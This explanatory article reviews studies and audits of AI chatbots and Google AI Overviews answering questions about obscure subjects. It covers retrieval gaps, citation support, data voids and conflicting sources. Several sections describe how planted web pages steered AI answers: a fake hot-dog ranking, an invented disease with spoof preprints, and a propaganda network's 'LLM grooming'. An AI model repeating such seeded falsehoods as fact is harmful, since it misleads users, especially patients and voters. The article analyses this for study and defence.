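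Next, the engine ranks the pages it has. One common method, BM25, scores a page by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, which suits unusual names. Another method, dense retrieval, uses a trained model to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. This can match a question to a passage that uses different words, but it works less well for names that were rare in the retrieval model's training data. In *RPDR* (2026), dense retrievers had trouble with obscure names that differed by only a few letters, because they mainly matched the common part, such as "John". *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier tests in which dense retrievers did far worse than BM25 on simple questions about named things. It concludes that retrievers have their own long-tail problem, in addition to the language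 model's.

The model then reads passages from some of the top pages. If it reads only a few passages from the long watershed plan for the Pequonnock, it can miss the one with the answer. Missing a passage about the Yangtze matters less, because many other pages repeat the same facts.

Finally, the model writes an answer and attaches links. Where the pages leave gaps, it may fill them from memory, which is least reliable for the subjects with the most gaps. The linked page may not support what it adds.

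*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about pictures by looking things up in Wikipedia and Wikidata. It was right 74% of the time about subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month, but only 41% of the time about subjects with fewer than 100. The researchers reviewed 1,200 failures and found that in 26%, the collection it searched had nothing on the subject. In 12%, the system missed an entry that was there, and in 8% it found the right entry but still gave a wrong answer.

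The paper attributes the gap between popular and obscure subjects to the collection, because a rival system had a gap of almost the same size. The similarity doesn't establish this, since both systems may also be bad at recognising an obscure person or building in a picture.

*Think Before You Link* (2026) tested a narrower skill, working out which Wikidata entry a name refers to. Search helped an 8-billion-parameter model most where it was weakest, with a gain of 18.8% on subjects with sparse Wikidata entries compared with 3.8% across the whole test. Failed searches still caused 72% of the remaining errors. Reasoning without search made no significant difference for rare subjects, perhaps because a model of that size had not stored the relevant facts. Accuracy fell more steeply for subjects with sparse entries and few Wikipedia language editions than for subjects with few page views. Studies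 that sort subjects by page views, as most do, may therefore underestimate how hard the rarest ones are.

### When searching made answers worse

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), an early study of search and popularity, introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata. The questions cover 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's director, and the study measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 answered only 19% correctly from memory, and a far smaller model with 6 billion parameters answered 15%, so greater size improved accuracy only a little.

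The researchers then searched Wikipedia for each question and placed the top paragraph before the question. With that help, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat the unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. But on popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without the paragraph. The table shows how the paragraph changed GPT-3's answers and how often it contained the right answer.

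| From memory | With the paragraph | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Overall, search raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34% to 41%. But it also changed one answer in ten from right to wrong, usually because the retrieved paragraph didn't contain the answer and GPT-3 relied on it anyway.

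The researchers therefore searched only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold, set separately for each kind of fact. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than any version that treated every question alike. It combined retrieved paragraphs with background paragraphs that GPT-3 wrote.

*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) refined the rule to consider how common both the subject and the kind of fact are. Large models often recalled common kinds of fact about fairly obscure subjects, but did worse than retrieval on rare combinations of subject and fact. A rule based only on the subject would trigger some unnecessary searches about a small town, and could skip a useful search for a well-known town's founding year.

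The models in both studies are now very old, and in the PopQA study GPT-3 had only one paragraph to work from. A current chatbot can search several times and compare pages, so one bad result is less likely to spoil an answer.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested commercial chatbots with their own search tools switched on. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected the day's articles from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish and the French-language service for Africa. Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into five-option multiple-choice questions, 25 per service per day, each about a specific detail such as a figure, a name or a date. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers.

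| Model | US and Canada | Hindi | All six services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 90% | 96% |
| Grok 4 | 97% | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 88% | 94% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 55% | 69% |

Most of these scores are high for events only hours old, and they depended on search. On the US and Canada questions, where guessing would give 20%, the five models other than GPT-4o mini scored 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it.

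The multiple-choice format also raised the chatbots' scores. On one day in April, the researchers asked 150 questions with and without answer options. Accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the chatbots had to produce the answer themselves, as they would in a summary.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so Suzgun and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to search. GPT-5's results support this explanation. Without search, it scored similarly on the US and Canada questions (about 58%) and the Hindi ones (about 60%). Search added 31 points to the US and Canada score but only 15 to the Hindi score.

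For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. This may be partly because the researchers sent every question from servers in the United States. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) acknowledges that the servers' location may have favoured English pages.

The choice of stories also explains some of the gap. BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education news, and the chatbots did worse on those topics in every language. Topic doesn't explain the whole gap, because Hindi still came last when the researchers compared only education stories. The weaker results on local news are the closest this audit comes to comparing popular and niche subjects, and they agree with the tests of memory.

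### Finding the wrong page

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had not found enough relevant material. These failures clustered around small local details. In Hindi, they often involved incidents in villages, local administration, or remarks by people English-language media rarely cover. In another 32.7%, the chatbot had answered from a related source that gave different details. It had found the right source but misread it in only 3.3% of cases.

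A question about Indian sailors shows how a related source can mislead. According to a BBC Hindi article, 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The audit asked for this percentage in Hindi, without mentioning the BBC, and offered 5%, 7%, 10%, 12% and 15% as choices. English-language maritime sources generally give 10% to 12%, and GPT-5 found an English-language industry site and answered 10%.

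GPT-5's answer was not invented and seems to match the page it cited, so a faithfulness test would probably pass it, and a reader who followed the link would find nothing wrong. The audit counted the answer as an error because it did not match the BBC article. The audit did not establish which figure is right, or whether the two sources counted different groups of sailors in different years.

Some of the other errors are debatable for the same reason. The BBC reported that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 took the figures for each season from Wikipedia, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose "five million". The audit marked this answer wrong, though Grok 4's method was reasonable.

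It is also hard to separate failures to find information from failures to read it correctly. BBC Afrique reported that Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida, administered a grant of about 2 hectares from 1813. Grok 4's answer mentioned this grant, giving its size as 5 acres, but then chose a later one of 350 acres. Suzgun and colleagues present this as a failure of retrieval or grounding, even though Grok's answer included the right figure. The three judge models assigned the same cause to only 54.5% of the errors, so the percentages are approximate.

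Even so, the audit suggests why search works better for widely covered events. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it. Claude still answered 90% of the questions correctly, because other outlets had reported most of the same facts. If the only report of a council decision is in a local newspaper that blocks AI companies, the chatbot has no other source. The BBC is also prominent in search results, and Suzgun and colleagues expect chatbots to do worse on stories from less prominent outlets.

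### Questions that contain a mistake

People often get details wrong when they ask about something unfamiliar. To test how chatbots handle this, Suzgun and colleagues put one false detail into each of 100 multiple-choice questions about US and Canadian news and added a sixth answer choice for cases where none of the other five was right. One question asked what share of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported a figure of 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that found the article and copied the number would confirm the user's mistake.

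The four chatbots in this test scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions from the same four days, but 19% to 70% when the questions contained a false detail.

| Model | Flagged the false detail | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did little better than the roughly 17% expected from guessing. Grok often found the right facts without pointing out the mistake in the question. Claude usually pointed out the mistake but often failed to choose the right option. Claude's behaviour may be more useful than Grok's, because the reader at least learns that something is wrong with the question.

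These questions were designed to mislead, so the scores do not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. The test also covered only English-language news, much of it prominent. A question that contains a mistake could be riskier when the subject is niche, because the person asking is less likely to know the facts and the search will return fewer pages that could correct the mistake.

### Google's AI Overviews

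Many people see AI summaries in search results without opening a chatbot. Google places its AI Overviews above the ordinary results for some searches, and reports that more than two billion people use them. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending queries into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

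A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. It classified 11.0% as unsupported. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. For example, one overview claimed that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would only loop around it.

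The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower. The researchers did not read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, and many of the claims they counted as unsupported came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. An unsupported claim can also be true, as with the Pequonnock's drainage area.

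The sites that the overviews cited were more credible on average than the other results on the first page, scoring 0.73 versus 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was not significant on one of three alternative credibility measures. But Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources and the share of supported claims were largely independent. A link to a respected newspaper is therefore little evidence that the newspaper reported what the overview attributes to it.

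In the study, the cited pages supported 94.8% of claims about health, 93.7% about politics and 91.8% about science, but only 76.9% about jobs and education and 48.2% about climate. The lowest figures come largely from the method. Most of the climate queries asked about the weather, and the forecasts had changed by the time the researchers saved the cited pages. Queries about school closures caused a similar problem in jobs and education, and support there rose to 87.7% once the researchers removed them. After similar corrections elsewhere, every category except climate was between 85.9% and 94.8%.

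Xu and colleagues suggest that support is higher where more authoritative text exists. That would fit the pattern for niche subjects, but they didn't measure how much text there was, and their categories are too broad to test the idea. Health, for example, covers both depression and body dysmorphic disorder, and it produced only 74 overviews. The main limitation is that every query was trending when the researchers used it, so the study contains few of the obscure searches that would show whether the gap remains.

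The overviews also changed from day to day. When the same query produced an overview on two different days, the cited pages were identical in only 0.24% of cases. Someone who checks one overview therefore learns little about what the next person to search will see.

### The Oumi audit and Google's objections

Oumi, an AI start-up that makes software for detecting unsupported claims, audited AI Overviews for the *New York Times* with harder questions. It used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 factual questions that OpenAI published. Each question had to have one undisputed answer that would not change over time and had to have led GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to make something up.

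GPT-5 judged whether each Google AI Overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited sources supported each claim. Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that the overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after it switched to Gemini 3.

The Decoder reports that over the same period, the share of correct answers that readers could not confirm from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%. In the February test, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported, and the sources supported 67% of individual claims.

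Google objected that the audit used one AI system to grade another, that SimpleQA was "known for being full of errors", and that its questions did not resemble real searches. Oumi replied that people had checked a sample of its judgements by hand, though the sample it describes contained only 25 accurate overviews. It also pointed out that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. That is a fair answer, but a three-point difference still matters when the reported error rate is only 9%.

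The objection about real searches is stronger. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz it was "somewhat valid". People mostly search for easier things, so the audit can't give an error rate for Google as a whole. For niche subjects, though, difficult questions are more informative than trending ones. A score of 91% on questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong suggests that search can find many single facts a model might not recall. But Oumi did not sort the questions by popularity, and some may be hard for reasons other than obscurity.

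The 91% figure also covers only the fact the question asked for. An overview usually adds other details. Oumi checked whether the sources supported those details, but not whether they were true. Someone who wants a summary of a little-known subject depends on them as much as on the main answer.

Oumi found that 33% of claims were unsupported, three times the 11% that Xu and colleagues found, but the two audits checked claims against different amounts of text. Oumi used only the short passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues read the whole page. Oumi would therefore have counted a claim as unsupported if its support was two paragraphs further down. We can't tell from these audits how much of the difference comes from Oumi's harder questions.

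## What happens when the few available sources are false?

The audits of Google's AI Overviews compared each claim with the pages that the overview cited. An overview can pass that check and still be wrong if the cited page is false. Other pages will usually contradict a false page about a well-covered subject, but a niche subject may have no other pages, so the whole answer can come from a single page written as a joke or an advertisement.

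### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which relevant material is limited, missing or "deeply problematic". Golebiewski and boyd point out that many more people search for basketball than for underwater basket weaving.

Most data voids do little harm because hardly anyone searches for those terms. According to the 2019 edition of *Data voids*, the trouble starts when something such as breaking news or a reporter's use of an unfamiliar phrase sends many people to the same term at once. Some manipulators then work quickly to fill the void. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes others who started with new terms and built up a body of material around them, so that anyone who looked one up would be drawn further in.

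Manipulators could already exploit the search engines Golebiewski and boyd wrote about, which return lists of links. But someone who searches for a rare term and gets a list of one personal blog and two shops can see how little there is and who wrote it. A chatbot turns the same three pages into fluent paragraphs, which can hide this. Readers can't rely on the answer's length to spot the problem either, since GPT-5 wrote almost as much about obscure rivers as about famous ones.

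The chatbot may still show links, but few people seem to follow them. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain says that Google now sends up to 70% less traffic to other sites for some kinds of search. A chatbot could in principle do better than a list of links by declining to answer or warning that it found only one source. The cases below show how often chatbots did neither.

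### Rocks and glue

Google ran into this problem soon after it launched AI Overviews in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that one overview recommended eating "the right rocks" for their minerals, and that another suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on.

In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, Google attributed the answer about eating rocks to a data void. Few serious pages discussed eating rocks, but a satirical article did, and a geological software company had republished it. The overview linked to the company's page and accurately repeated its false advice.

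Google blamed the glue answer on sarcastic forum posts. A data void is a poor explanation for this error, because the system used a joke even though the web is full of sensible advice about pizza. Both errors date from the product's first weeks and are poor evidence about current systems, but a similar weakness was easy to exploit in 2026.

### A contest that never took place

In February 2026, Germain spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put it on his personal website, which gets little traffic. In it, he claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at an imaginary championship in South Dakota. He put himself first, followed by some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to let him use their names.

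Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude did not do so. A day is far too short for a new page to enter a model's training data, so ChatGPT and Google must have found the article through search.

Germain wrote about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, a topic no other page covered. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for the topic show a flat line. A question about the best ones also assumes that somebody has ranked these journalists. The experiment therefore shows that one page on an obscure site can be enough to shape an AI answer when no other page addresses the question. It doesn't show that one page could change an answer about a well-covered subject such as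 the Yangtze, or how many of the questions people really ask are so poorly covered.

Claude may have succeeded because it found the page and judged it unreliable, or because its search never returned it. One success on one joke does not establish that Claude resists false pages in general.

Once a false claim has filled a void, a later one may not displace it. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider put herself first in an article about a later contest, but the AI system kept naming Germain. He could not remember whether the system was Google's or ChatGPT. He thinks the main reason was that the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can strengthen it by adding to the pages that mention it, but this is a guess based on one failed attempt.

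Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were good with hula hoops. After the BBC story came out, his interviewer at Scientific American searched for them during the recording, and Google's overview described a nonexistent Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain cites a study of requests for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Germain also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study its maker had put online. Many products have few independent reviews, so the maker's page may be the most detailed one available.

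Google has since updated its spam policies to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, though eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that the company calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced. Offending sites may drop in the rankings or disappear from search results, according to ForkLog, a news site. Southern notes in Search Engine Journal that Google has not indicated how it will enforce the policy.

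Even strict enforcement of a spam policy would leave part of the problem unsolved, because the policy targets manipulation. The satire about eating rocks was not meant to manipulate anyone, and neither is an honest mistake on the only page about a small river.

### A disease that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show students how web material ends up in a chatbot's answers. In 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly discolours the eyelids of people who look at screens too much. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer-reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

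They made the papers easy to recognise as fakes. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues, 2024), which has invented authors as well as an invented disease, describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". It lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser". Specialists could also notice that the "blue" light in the trial has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red, and that the participants include skin types Q and Z on a scale that goes from I to VI.

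The paper's reference list also made the disease look established. It includes three articles with bixonimania in their titles, two of them dated 2023, before the team had published the name.

*AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" on 13 April 2024. That same month, Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched.

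Copilot gave its answer before the first preprint appeared on 26 April and the second on 6 May, so it had only blog posts and similar traces to draw on. Kumar and many others say that chatbots treated fake papers as real, but the dates don't fit that account, at least for Copilot. The first blog post was only about four weeks old, so Copilot is also unlikely to have learned of the disease in training. It almost certainly found the disease through search, as ChatGPT and Google later found Germain's contest.

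Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted her experiment to follow a false term through Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use as training data. The chatbots' answers do not show whether any model learned about the disease that way.

How the chatbots responded depended on the question. When someone asked about bixonimania by name, they had only the false pages to draw on. When Osmanovic Thunström instead described pink eyelids, a well-covered subject, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. The fake condition was therefore most dangerous to someone who had already come across its name.

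### A false source gains a respectable one

A journal article then made the disease look more credible. For *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. In one sentence of their discussion, they describe bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cite the second preprint. Their measurements don't depend on that sentence, but the article appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, so a search for the disease could now return a respectable source.

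Osmanovic Thunström says this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she gives no before-and-after comparison. She also suspects that some researchers cite references suggested by AI systems without reading them. A chatbot's error could then enter a journal and serve as evidence for other chatbots, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

A data void can exist even where text is plentiful, because a subject can be popular with advertisers and still have little credible material on it. Banchhor and colleagues counted about 150 million search results on treatments for dark circles, but only around 100 indexed research articles on the condition.

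*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* reported on the experiment a week later. The preprint server has also withdrawn both papers. Many chatbots then began to call the disease fictional, which Kumar attributes to companies updating their databases. A simpler explanation is that a search for bixonimania now returns news stories about a hoax, so the chatbots may have accurate sources to read without being any better at recognising false ones.

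OpenAI, as quoted in Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*, says the models behind ChatGPT are now "significantly better" on medical questions. That may well be true, since the original answers came from 2024 models. But asking about bixonimania is no longer a fair test because the hoax is famous. A fair test would need a new fake disease that no journalist has written about.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has come closer to measuring how a correction changes AI answers. From February 2026, it asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before it published an article on each one, and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors. After publication, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken aircraft window corrected its answer, but two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of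 the Earth as real.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the trial has no error rate. Many of the questions were about pictures and videos, which test different skills from summarising text. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI made a similar objection about the channel. The trial still suggests that publishing a correction often helps but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

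### Russian propaganda sites

A joke about hot dogs fills one gap in the available sources, while the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. Researchers disagree about how this affects chatbots.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reports that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact about a third of the time, often citing Pravda articles. One claim was that a Russian strike had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before the story spread, the name had appeared online mainly in connection with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so the false story had few other sources to compete with.

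Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, describes the network as a deliberate attempt to corrupt AI systems, a tactic known as LLM grooming. The network's output looks better suited to machines than to human readers, and the Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan told a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark is much stronger evidence of what he hoped for than of any actual effect on AI. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells AI companies a service for blocking such claims.

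Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different figure. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site for any purpose.

Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, three were about broad claims that the mainstream press had covered and debunked, and the researchers based the other five on details they had found only in Pravda stories.

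| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Five on details from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The best evidence for the data void comes from two questions that differ by one word. The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025) lists the citations for each question. No chatbot cited a Pravda site when the researchers asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, but Copilot cited one all eight times when they asked the same about Armenia. Journalists have debunked the Ukrainian claim at length and paid much less attention to the Armenian one.

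The 34 citations are weaker evidence than they appear, however. They come from only five of the 13 questions, and Copilot produced 28 of the citations, mostly by giving the same kind of answer each time a question was repeated. Five equally narrow questions drew no Pravda citations. The researchers also wrote some questions to match stories that only Pravda sites carried, so searches for those details unsurprisingly led there.

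### Why one test found a third and the other a twentieth

The mix of questions explains little of the difference. Even if all 21 false answers came from the ten narrow questions, the rate for those would be under 7%.

The way each team questioned the chatbots may matter more. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions and requested a list of sources. NewsGuard's analysts take on roles, such as a voter or a worried parent, and Alyukov and colleagues say the company chose obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, including those of Mistral, Meta and You.com, which may have been weaker.

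The two sides also disagree about scoring. Alyukov and colleagues write that NewsGuard's count included some answers in which a chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. Sadeghi describes the same third of answers as repeating the claims as fact. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, so outsiders cannot check who is right.

Timing is another possibility. NewsGuard's report came out in March, and by late April chatbots could find its debunkings and the news coverage of them. The report itself may have partly filled the void for the questions that Alyukov and colleagues borrowed.

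The average is low, but the chatbots differed widely. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot cited Pravda sites in more than a quarter of its answers but seldom endorsed their claims. Across all four chatbots, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. A shortage of credible pages may explain why Copilot cited the network, but the study doesn't explain most of the false answers. Gemini's answers to the same question varied much more than the other chatbots' did, which suggests that some of its errors were guesses. Alyukov and colleagues think fabrication is unlikely to be the main cause, because they saw no invented links and several chatbots failed on the same questions, but they do not rule it out.

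A chatbot can mislead readers by citing a claim's source, even when it rejects the claim. In 30 answers, a chatbot listed a Pravda site without using it to support the claim. Ten of these answers described "conflicting reports", as if the site were one side of an honest disagreement, and only one identified Pravda as a source of disinformation.

The grooming and data-void explanations can both be true. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on neglected topics, whereas the Pravda network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. But a network that publishes so broadly will fill many voids without targeting them. Neither test can show whether the operators intended this, or whether any false claim entered a model through training.

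Both found that chatbots handled well-covered events better. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all except DeepSeek correctly described it as a Russian atrocity, while DeepSeek gave the Chinese government's position. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users will rarely meet this propaganda, because it appears only when someone asks a very specific question about a neglected topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

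The dispute matters most for the choice of remedy. Blocking the Pravda sites would be enough only if they were the whole problem. When NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing the network but repeated the same claims from other Russian propaganda sites. Blocking sites also doesn't provide chatbots with accurate sources. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more reporting on neglected subjects and suggest that search engines pass their existing warnings about data voids on to chatbots.

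Their 5% may also be too low for people who ask in other languages, because they asked all their questions in English. Sadeghi reports that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and refers to tests in which they were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. A claim that dozens of English-language newspapers have debunked may have no credible coverage in Gaelic.

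## What goes wrong when sources disagree or are out of date?

A chatbot can easily find pages about a famous subject, but those pages may contradict each other, and many will be out of date. Few subjects had more news coverage in the spring of 2025 than Donald Trump's tariffs. When public broadcasters tested four chatbots for the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists found significant problems in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", not counting faulty sourcing.

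### Four ways to mishandle a disagreement

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) use the example of whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. One of their sources is a news article about a large study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer among people who consumed a lot of artificial sweeteners. Another article describes what seems to be the same study, of 100,000 adults in France. If a second study followed 500,000 similar adults and found no increase, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a 13% rise, the two findings couldn't both be right.

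A model may report one finding and leave out the other. The sentence "People who consume a lot of artificial sweeteners have a 13% higher risk of cancer" matches the French study, so it would pass a faithfulness test against that study. The reader would not learn that a larger study found otherwise.

If the model writes that some studies have found a risk and others have not, it gives both results equal weight, and the reader doesn't learn that one study was five times the size of the other.

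Blending the figures is harder to spot. The average of 13% and zero is 6.5%, which neither study found. Researchers who combine studies first check that the studies measured the same thing, then give more weight to the more precise ones. Weighting these two by number of participants would give an increase of about 2%.

A summary can also leave out who made a claim. In a 2023 Reuters article that Wan and colleagues include, the secretary general of the International Sweeteners Association says a review of aspartame by the World Health Organization's cancer agency relies heavily on "widely discredited research". If a summary reports only that critics have questioned the research, the reader can't tell that this critic speaks for the sweetener industry.

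AI summaries create some apparent conflicts between sources. Two narrow findings about different doses or age groups may be compatible, but they can seem to contradict each other when a model states both as general claims.

### How models choose between conflicting pages

Wan and colleagues studied what makes a model's answer follow one page over another. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, then used Google to collect paragraphs that supported each answer. The set for Llama 2 had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model's answer matched the one the paragraph supported.

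Relevance to the question mattered most. Opening a paragraph with a sentence saying that it was about the question raised its win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more confident had little effect or lowered it. Favoring relevance in this way would help anyone who writes a page to match a particular question, as Germain did with his hot-dog ranking.

However, the experiment gave the models little chance to judge credibility, because Wan and colleagues removed web addresses, publication dates and page headings, and told the models to use only the supplied text. The study's yes-or-no labels are also crude. The Reuters article counts as evidence for "no", although its main news is that the cancer agency would list aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. The tested models, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, are now very old.

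More recent work tests whether models consider who published a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources, so that the reputation of a real newspaper could not affect the result. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference.

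A model may treat copies of the same claim as independent sources. This is a serious weakness on the web, where ten websites may republish one press release. Heavy coverage can make the problem worse, because popular claims are copied more often.

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model writes a report from conflicting pages. They split the report into claims and compared each claim with every page separately. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one page supports it and at least one contradicts it. The FActScore metric would miss such conflicts because it accepts a claim if any page supports it. In one example, four of a response's six claims were conflicted, but FActScore would have given the response 100%.

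They took 100 sets of conflicting pages from Wan and colleagues' collection and asked three models for a three-paragraph report on each subject. The table shows the average share of conflicted claims, so a lower number is better.

| Model | Plain request | Brief advice to hedge | Detailed rules on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

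Telling the models to acknowledge disagreement made almost no difference. The scoring may partly explain this. If a report attributes one view to one source and the opposite view to another, the software may split the sentence in two and count both halves as conflicted, a problem Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore don't show that half of the claims were misleading, and they may understate the benefit of the detailed rules, which asked for attribution.

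A second measure, the share of relevant pages that contradict a claim, averaged 15% across all of GPT-5.4-Mini's claims. Since about half of those claims were conflicted, contradicting pages made up at most about 28% of the relevant pages for a typical conflicted claim. The model therefore seems mostly to have sided with the majority of pages, which is a sensible rule only when the pages are independent rather than copies of one another.

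### Research agents on debate questions

A research agent is a chatbot mode that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these agents find both sides of an argument. It covered nine commercial systems, both ordinary search modes and research agents, using 168 questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website about contentious issues, and 135 questions from experts in various fields. The results are as of 27 August 2025.

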